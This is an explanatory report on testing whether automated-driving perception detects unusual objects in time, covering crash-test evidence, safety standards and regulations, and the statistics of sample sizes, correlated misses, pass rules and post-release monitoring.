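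A track study showed what the top rating had missed. Researchers drove five vehicles with that rating towards a range of stationary vehicles and imitation targets, as IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* describes. Heavy Duty Trucking gives the results:

| Target | Runs with a collision warning |
|---|---|
| Standard car target | About 9 in 10 |
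| School bus, fire truck, tractor-trailer, box trailer | Fewer than 8 in 10 |
| Two motorcycle targets | About 7 in 10 |

David Kidd, who led the study, suggested that motorcycles are too small for the sensors to identify easily and that the dimensions of very large vehicles confuse the software. The second explanation fits the results for 3D detectors, which do much worse on large vehicles than on cars. But the study measured warnings, so it can't show whether the software failed to detect the trailer, put it at the wrong distance or predicted the collision too late.

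The current test uses 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h) and includes a motorcycle and a trailer. In the first round, Honda's CR-V stopped or nearly stopped for the car target in every run. It did the same for the motorcycle at the two lower speeds but did not slow consistently at 43 mph, according to Carrier Management (2024). IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that in a later round, every vehicle rated "poor" hit the motorcycle even at 31 mph. Most of these vehicles gave timely warnings for the car and the trailer. The trailer result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vehicle only has to warn the driver 2.1 s before impact and doesn't have to brake.

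Crash records show a similar pattern. IIHS compared the rates of police-reported rear-end crashes from 2017 to 2021 for vehicles with and without AEB. The Car Guide's *Auto Braking Systems Less Effective With Motorcycles, Large Trucks, IIHS Finds* reports that the rates with AEB were 53% lower for crashes into other passenger vehicles, 38% lower for medium or heavy trucks and 41% lower for motorcycles. IIHS estimates that about 6,000 more crashes a year would be prevented in the US if AEB reduced truck and motorcycle crashes as much as it reduces crashes into passenger vehicles.

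Poor detection may not explain the whole gap. IIHS's *FCP 2.0 test protocol* cites earlier research suggesting that AEB also works less well at higher speeds, and crashes into trucks may happen at higher speeds on average. The track study is better evidence that vehicle type matters because it held the situation constant. Neither study covers unusual objects, but AEB probably does even worse with lost cargo, which is far less common in training data than trucks and motorcycles.

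### What the safety standards leave to the developer

Three voluntary standards cover perception in self-driving systems more broadly. They describe how a developer should find and manage risks, but none sets a detection distance or a pass mark for an unusual object.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's performance is limited. A detector that rejects a horse-drawn cart as background is an example. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

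| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The developer must make areas 2 and 3 small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. For area 2, it tests known scenarios, such as an overturned truck at night, and changes the system or restricts where it drives. For area 3, it searches for hazards it hasn't thought of, for example by driving long distances or varying simulated scenes at random. A scenario can move from area 3 to area 2. If nobody at Waymo had considered a pickup towed at an angle, that scenario was in area 3 until the first collision and in area 2 afterwards.

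ISO 21448 requires developers to define acceptable risk and how much testing would demonstrate it, and to justify both. Two developers can therefore follow the standard with very different amounts of evidence. Nobody can directly measure area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, so a claim that it is small depends on how widely the developer searched.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to systems that use machine learning. Developers specify what their training and test data must cover, look for gaps and consider whether each gap could cause a hazard. The near-absence of tree-hauling trucks from Cheng and colleagues' recordings would be such a gap. The specification does not set a minimum number of examples, so developers must decide how many are enough. A tester can at least ask for the list of gaps and the reason for accepting each one.

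UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes for the developer to address or explain why they don't apply, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. The standard doesn't require particular tests or set pass marks.

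If a safety case claims that a car detects lost cargo in time on dry roads at up to 100 km/h, the developer would need to show detection at 92 m for several kinds of cargo, along with the measured delay and braking. UL 4600 also has developers track safety metrics once vehicles are on the road, so a mattress first detected at 60 m should count as evidence against the claim. Testers benefit mainly because the developer has to state a number that someone else can check.

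### Detection range in binding rules

The clearest legal requirement for detection range is in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which amendments raised to 130 km/h from 2023. The manufacturer must declare a forward detection range that meets a minimum for the system's top speed. The table compares some of these minimums with the required detection distances for a car, calculated as before.

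| Top speed | Minimum range in Regulation 157 | Required distance, dry road | Required distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 40 m | 63 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 63 m | 105 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 92 m | 156 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 126 m | 219 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 145 m | 253 m |

At 80 km/h and above, the minimums closely match the stopping formula with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s². They are long enough for a dry road but far too short for a wet one, so the regulation also requires the system to adapt, for instance by slowing down in bad weather. With a range of 90 m, a car on a wet road should drive no faster than about 74 km/h.

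The approval laboratory checks the declared range with a target that represents a road user, such as a motorcycle or pedestrian. A car with an approved range of 150 m could therefore detect a loose tyre only at 40 m. The regulation's tests for unexpected obstacles use a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, and a target that represents a blocked lane. More generally, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A ladder on a motorway is foreseeable, but the regulation gives no distance at which the system must detect one.

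A newer UN regulation covers automated driving systems in general. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation 185, for cars, buses and trucks. It centers on a safety case and a safety management system, and the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). This approach can cover lost cargo and overturned trucks, but the manufacturer must propose and defend the detection distances.

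Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. It could not take effect before the last week of that month, because countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation. The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the US that don't use the UN approval system. Each country has to put it into effect through its own rulemaking (Sidley, 2026). Regulation 157 may have changed, since a paper from the Council of the EU lists it among the regulations up for amendment at the June session. A tester should check the latest consolidated text before relying on the minimum ranges.

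EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it limited approvals to small series. It names debris and lost cargo among the obstacles that a system may have to detect and respond to, so it comes closer than the braking tests to requiring detection of unusual objects. However, the manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable safety. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a guide, which is too broad to determine how often a detector may miss an object such as a tyre.

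In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't specify detection distances, and the detailed requirements depend on later regulations and guidance. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

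### Fixed targets or the developer's own cases

Fixed targets make results comparable. If a CR-V stops for a motorcycle target at 37 mph and another car hits the same target at 31 mph, a buyer knows that both cars faced the same task. Safety cases don't allow this comparison. One developer might test 20 kinds of lost cargo at 92 m and another five kinds at 60 m, and both might report that their systems detect cargo reliably.

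The usual objection to official tests is that manufacturers design cars to pass them. Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP seems to agree, saying in CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* that "We need to step away from those single point optimisations." The IIHS track study supports the objection only in part. The five vehicles warned just as often for an ordinary saloon, an SUV and a pickup as for the standard car target, but they did worse with trailers and motorcycles, which are very different from that target and were not in the old test. These results support adding more kinds of target to official tests, but not giving up fixed targets.

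Test cases chosen by the developer can cover far more, because the developer knows where the system will drive, what its training data lacks and which objects its fleet has already missed. But the developer also has an incentive to leave out the hardest cases. Outsiders can limit this by setting the distances and pass marks and choosing some of the objects.

Euro NCAP's mixture of predictions and random checks would suit unusual objects. A test organization could publish a list of several dozen, each with a speed and road condition that determine the required detection distance. The developer would declare the distance at which its system reliably detects each object and finalize the software, and the organization would then stage tests with a few objects chosen at random. Developers might still train on every listed object. Their cars would then handle those objects more safely, but the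 test results would overstate how well they handle others. Some of the test objects should therefore come from a second list that the organization keeps secret.

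## Setting sample sizes and deciding whether the system passes

A car that detects a towed trailer in time on all 20 approaches of a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%. A test plan therefore has to specify how many approaches to make and what result counts as a pass before the first run.

### The test grid and its cost

A test grid has one cell for each combination of object kind, distance bin and image zone. For example, a grid for a car that drives at up to 100 km/h might have 12 kinds of object, five distance bins ending at 30, 63, 92, 105 and 156 m, and three zones covering bearings of 0 to 6, 6 to 20 and 20 to 75 degrees, for a total of 180 cells.

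If the detector misses a share p of objects, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n:

upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 encounters without a miss, and covering the whole grid takes 54,000. At half an hour per encounter on a test track, that would take about 13 years of 40-hour weeks.

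The table gives exact numbers for two targets, both at 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Encounters to show that the system finds at least 90% | Encounters to show that it finds at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft and spacecraft use the same arithmetic. One of NASA's standard methods requires 29 flawed specimens to show a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence.

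These sample sizes limit the chance of passing a bad system, but a good system can still fail. A detector that misses 0.5% of objects, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. Allowing two misses in 628 encounters raises its chance of passing to 39%. The tester must choose the number of allowed misses in advance, because adding runs after each miss until the total looks acceptable invalidates the bound.

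### Why frames are not independent

Counting frames instead of encounters seems to make the problem disappear. At ten frames a second, three approaches of 10 s each supply 300 frames. But frames from one approach are not independent. The number of independent frames that an encounter is worth depends on the correlation between its frames, which is 0 if a miss in one frame has no bearing on the others and 1 if the detector finds the object in every frame or in none:

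effective frames = frames ÷ (1 + (frames − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 frames are worth 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two, independent frames. A faster camera would hardly help, because at this correlation that number never exceeds two. If the detector gets through three such encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the share of encounters in which it fails is 63%, not the 1% that 300 independent frames would give.

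Correlation matters even more for runs of misses. Two detectors can both have 90% recall but very different chances of missing an object five frames in a row. If a detector misses each object in 10% of frames, independently, the chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If it misses one object in ten in every frame and always detects the rest, the chance is one in ten.

The cause of an error often shows whether it will recur from frame to frame. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), position errors caused by rain are independent of each other, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car recur because the surface stays the same. Most unusual objects are like the reflective car because what makes them unusual, such as a truck lying on its side, is still there in the next frame.

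A tracker that assumes misses are independent can underestimate the probability that a missed object exists. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car in the KITTI dataset that a detector lost for three frames, probably because it was black and far away. After those three frames, a tracker that assumes independent misses in 5% of frames would cut its estimate of the probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. A tracker that assumes misses persist would still estimate it at 0.875.

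The longest detection gap a vehicle can tolerate depends on the tracker and the situation. In the case studied in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each missed frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, about a quarter of gaps last 14 frames or more.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated one vehicle following another. Raising the detection rate above about 75% prevented no further collisions. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect. When a pedestrian crossed the road, however, even brief tracking losses were dangerous if they were frequent, because the software could not estimate the pedestrian's velocity. The tester should therefore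 record each encounter as one result, such as "detected by 92 m and never lost for longer than the tracker can bridge", and set a stricter limit on gaps for objects that cross the road.

### Cutting the cost

Most of the 54,000 encounters are unnecessary, but each saving rests on an assumption that the tester should write down.

The first way to reduce testing is to drop cells that cannot lead to a collision. Suppose eight of the 12 kinds of object lie still, like tyres and mattresses, and the other four move. The still ones matter only in the zone straight ahead, while the moving ones matter in all three zones, which leaves 8 + 4 × 3, or 20, combinations of kind and zone. This assumes that the car never turns sharply towards a still object, so it does not hold for a car that turns at junctions. A few runs in the dropped cells are worth keeping as a check.

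Each approach passes through all five distance bins and can supply one result to each, so the 20 combinations need about 300 approaches each, or 6,000 in total. The five results from one approach are not independent, so the tester must not add them together.

Some test material, such as images with objects pasted in, shows each object at only one distance. With this material, the tester should concentrate on distances near the required one, since testing a truck at 20 m or 400 m provides little information about detection at 92 m. This assumes that detection worsens steadily with distance. Some closer examples are still necessary because a detector may detect a tanker from farther away but miss it against the sky between 90 and 70 m.

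Pooling cells with a statistical model saves more. Crack inspectors tried testing each small range of crack sizes separately in the 1970s, according to AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, and gave up because it took too many specimens. Most now fit one curve to all sizes. With distance in place of crack size, the usual curve is:

log(share found ÷ share missed) = a − b × distance

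With illustrative values of a = 8 and b = 0.05 per metre, the detector finds 97% of objects at 92 m, 90% at 116 m and half at 160 m. In *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, Annis and Gandossi (2012) recommend at least 60 targets for fitting such a curve. With fewer targets, the fit may fail or the curve may slope the wrong way. Testing five bins separately to the 90% standard would take at least 145 targets.

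The fitted curve assumes that detection approaches 100% at close range. If the detector misses one in ten mirror-finished tankers no matter how close they are, the true curve levels off at 90%, and the fitted curve will overestimate detection near the car.

The model in *PEM* pools neighbouring cells instead. It assumes that each cell resembles the average of its neighbours unless the data show otherwise, so a cell with no data takes that average. This is reasonable if performance declines gradually towards the edge of the image, but it would smooth away a narrow blind spot. Pooling different kinds of object is riskier, because a detector that finds 95% of towed pickups may find only 30% of loose tyres.

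Finally, a tester can run all 6,000 approaches in simulation and repeat a sample of them on a test track. This works better for finding weak cells than for certifying strong ones, because the size of the sample limits what the simulation can prove. If the simulator and the track agree in all 30 approaches staged on both, they could still disagree in almost 10% of cases, which is ten times the miss rate the tester wants to rule out.

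### The decision rule

The system passes at a given speed if, for each kind of object in each zone, the lower confidence bound of the reliable detection distance exceeds the required detection distance. If any combination of object and zone fails, the system fails at that speed, even if its average across the other combinations is good.

In crack inspection, the standards body ASTM similarly uses an upper bound for the crack size that an inspector can find with a given probability and confidence, because missing a larger crack is worse. For a vehicle, the cautious choice is a lower bound on distance.

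A car passes through every distance on its way to the object, so each test run gives its own detection distance. This is the greatest distance from which the system detects the object all the way in, apart from gaps that the tracker can bridge. The tester can sort these distances and read off the bound without fitting a curve. Crack inspectors need a curve because each crack has only one size, and the results have to cover other sizes too.

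Suppose the tester makes 61 approaches and wants to estimate the distance reached in 90% of encounters. Whatever that distance is, there is a 95% chance that at least three approaches fall short of it, so the third-shortest result is a 95% lower confidence bound.

### A towed trailer at two speeds

In this example, a towed trailer has stopped in the car's lane on a dry road. The tester makes 61 approaches at each speed, changing the trailer, place or time of day each time. All the numbers except the required distances are invented.

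| | 80 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Required detection distance | 63 m | 92 m |
| Three shortest detection distances | 61, 72 and 83 m | 64, 73 and 81 m |
| Approaches with detection too late | 1 of 61 | 6 of 61 |
| Lower bound of reliable detection distance | 83 m | 81 m |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

At 80 km/h the bound of 83 m exceeds the required 63 m, so the car passes even though it detected one trailer 2 m too late. At 100 km/h it detected 55 of 61 trailers in time, just over 90%, but it fails because, given this sample size, the true share of late detections could be as high as 18%.

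The pass applies only to dry roads. At 80 km/h on a wet road, the required distance is 105 m, and the tester would need to run separate approaches in the rain.

The 90% standard keeps the number of approaches in the example small, but it is too lenient for an object as common as a trailer because it allows a late detection in one encounter in ten. A 99% standard needs at least 299 approaches at each speed. A tester can choose the standard by starting with how often the fleet will meet the object. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped trailers a year and the developer can justify no more than one late detection among them, the standard has to be 99.9%, which takes about 3,000 approaches at each speed.

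### After a failure

The quickest remedy is to cap the car's speed at 90 km/h. The required distance at that speed is 77 m, which is less than the 81 m bound, so the developer would need no further tests if detection is no worse at lower speeds. However, the car would drive more slowly than the traffic around it.

Another choice is to narrow the operational design domain, for example by allowing the car to drive only in daylight. Suppose 20 of the 61 approaches took place at dusk and accounted for five of the six late detections. That leaves 41 daylight approaches with one late detection, but the 90% standard requires 46 approaches when one detection is late. The tester also chose the daylight restriction after seeing the results, and almost any set of failures has something in common by chance. The tester therefore needs a fresh set of daylight approaches to evaluate the restriction.

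An additional sensor, such as a lidar with a longer range, can help if the trailer was too small or dark in the image. After adding one, the tester has to measure detection, system delay and the rate of false braking again.

Retraining is the least predictable remedy because it can change the result in any cell, and it may not fix the fault. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety researcher Koopman cites Waymo's trouble with school buses as a case where more training did not work. Koopman also suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior harder to correct.

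Once the developer has trained on the failed approaches, retesting on them measures only whether the detector has memorized them. The retest needs cases kept out of training, separated by whole encounters and preferably by trailer and location. If frames from one approach are in both the training set and the test, the detector is being tested on an encounter it has already seen. Repeated retests also make it more likely that a system passes by luck. A system that only just misses the standard has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so if ten retrained versions all just miss it, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 40%. The tester can limit this by requiring higher confidence at each attempt and reporting every attempt.

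### Objects nobody listed

Passing all 20 combinations shows nothing about a kind of object that is not on the list. The tester can still estimate how often such objects turn up, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance that the next encounter is with a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ encounters

If a fleet has logged 2,000 encounters with unusual objects, and 40 kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next unusual object is a new kind is about 2%. A fleet that meets 50 unusual objects a day would then meet about one new kind a day. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to kinds that have appeared too few times, which suits a test plan better, because three examples of a steamroller are not enough to decide whether the system passes.

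Testers naturally check this estimate as they go and stop when it looks low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, built a bound that remains valid however often the tester looks. They applied it to new kinds of failure, but it works equally well for new kinds of object. The method resembles a bet that the chance of a new kind is below some limit, such as 2%. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each encounter by:

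1 + bet size × (limit − result)

The result is 1 for a new kind and 0 otherwise. When the stake reaches 20, the tester can stop with 95% confidence. With a bet size of 1, each encounter without a new kind multiplies the stake by 1.02, and a new kind multiplies it by 0.02. A stake that starts at 1 reaches 20 after 152 encounters in a row without a new kind, almost the same as the 150 that the 3 ÷ n rule gives. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times because new kinds are common early on and would otherwise nearly wipe out the stake.

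Reaching even a modest limit can take a long time. In a test on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, Li and colleagues needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The bound also assumes that test encounters come from the same mix of roads as later driving, or from one that differs in a known way, so a result from Phoenix does not carry over to Boston. The bound does not account for severity either, so the remaining 2% could be plastic bags or fallen power lines.

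### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman (2018) argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that the usual response to a failure, fixing it and continuing to drive, may achieve very little. His example is two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and each drive a billion miles in testing.

| | Fleet 1 | Fleet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
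| Kinds seen in testing | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| After fixing every kind seen | Almost no surprises left | One every 1.01 million miles |

The second fleet has about 1,000 surprises during testing, and fixing them all makes the car only 1% safer. When the rare kinds together account for this much of the risk, the distribution has a heavy tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that test driving and fixing each failure may never achieve acceptable safety, and that vehicles must also detect when they encounter something new.

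The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show which fleet resembles a real one, and Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Good's estimate can help settle this. In the first fleet, almost no kind of surprise appears exactly once. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the next surprise has an estimated 99% chance of being new. A developer with good logs can estimate how heavy its own tail is, and a regulator can ask for the figure. Some kinds of real surprise are also more common than others, which neither fleet allows for, so early fixes probably help more than later ones.

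The example also assumes that each fix works for only one kind of surprise. A detector that learns to stop for any solid object in the lane handles mattresses, ladders and sofas at once. If each of the 1,000 fixes in the second fleet also worked for 50 kinds that nobody had seen, about half the surprises would disappear. This is another reason to prefer class-agnostic detection to adding classes one at a time. Testers can measure this effect by checking whether the detector finds more sofas after a fix for ladders.

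Developers can also accept that they will not catch everything. Koopman now writes that what matters is whether they can catch enough for the remaining risk to be tolerable, and he thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. The truck developer Kodiak says it counts missing evidence against release in its risk assessment, which steers its tests towards scenarios it has not explored. This is sensible, but Kodiak can only count scenarios that someone has thought to include.

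Robotaxi companies already rely on people to handle some surprises remotely. Koopman lists four conditions for this to be safe: the vehicle must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to resolve the situation, and the assistant must rarely make mistakes. A car that doesn't detect a mattress fails the first condition because it won't request help. Time is also short, since a car at 100 km/h covers 92 m in 3.3 s, while an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. Remote help therefore works for a car that has already slowed or stopped, which still depends on the detector finding the object.

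### Monitoring after release

The fleet encounters far more unusual objects than any test includes, so the developer should keep applying the decision rule after release. Software can work back from later frames to find the distance at which the system began detecting each object, then compare it with the distance required for the speed and road surface at the time.

To make the comparison useful, the developer can set an alarm level. Suppose the tests supported a late-detection rate of 1% for stopped trailers, and the fleet meets 500 of them a month. The developer would expect five late detections a month. At that rate, ten or more would occur by chance in about 3% of months, so ten is a reasonable level at which to investigate and, if the cause isn't clear, lower the speed limit.

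These logs omit objects that the system never detected. *TRIM* (2026) calls such misses silent because the planner receives no sign of a problem. It describes a monitor that checks a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames for patterns associated with missed objects. The monitor is intended as a lightweight warning signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. Developers can also have people label a random sample of recordings, run a larger, slower detector over the day's data, and examine every unexplained bump, hard brake or complaint.

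Developers should count encounters with new kinds of object separately. If the share of encounters that involve new kinds stops falling, or jumps when the service opens in another city, the list of test objects is out of date. Koopman argues that developers should fix a problem the first time they see it rather than wait for a crash or a news story. Fixing problems early matters more as a fleet grows, because its cars meet each rare object more often.
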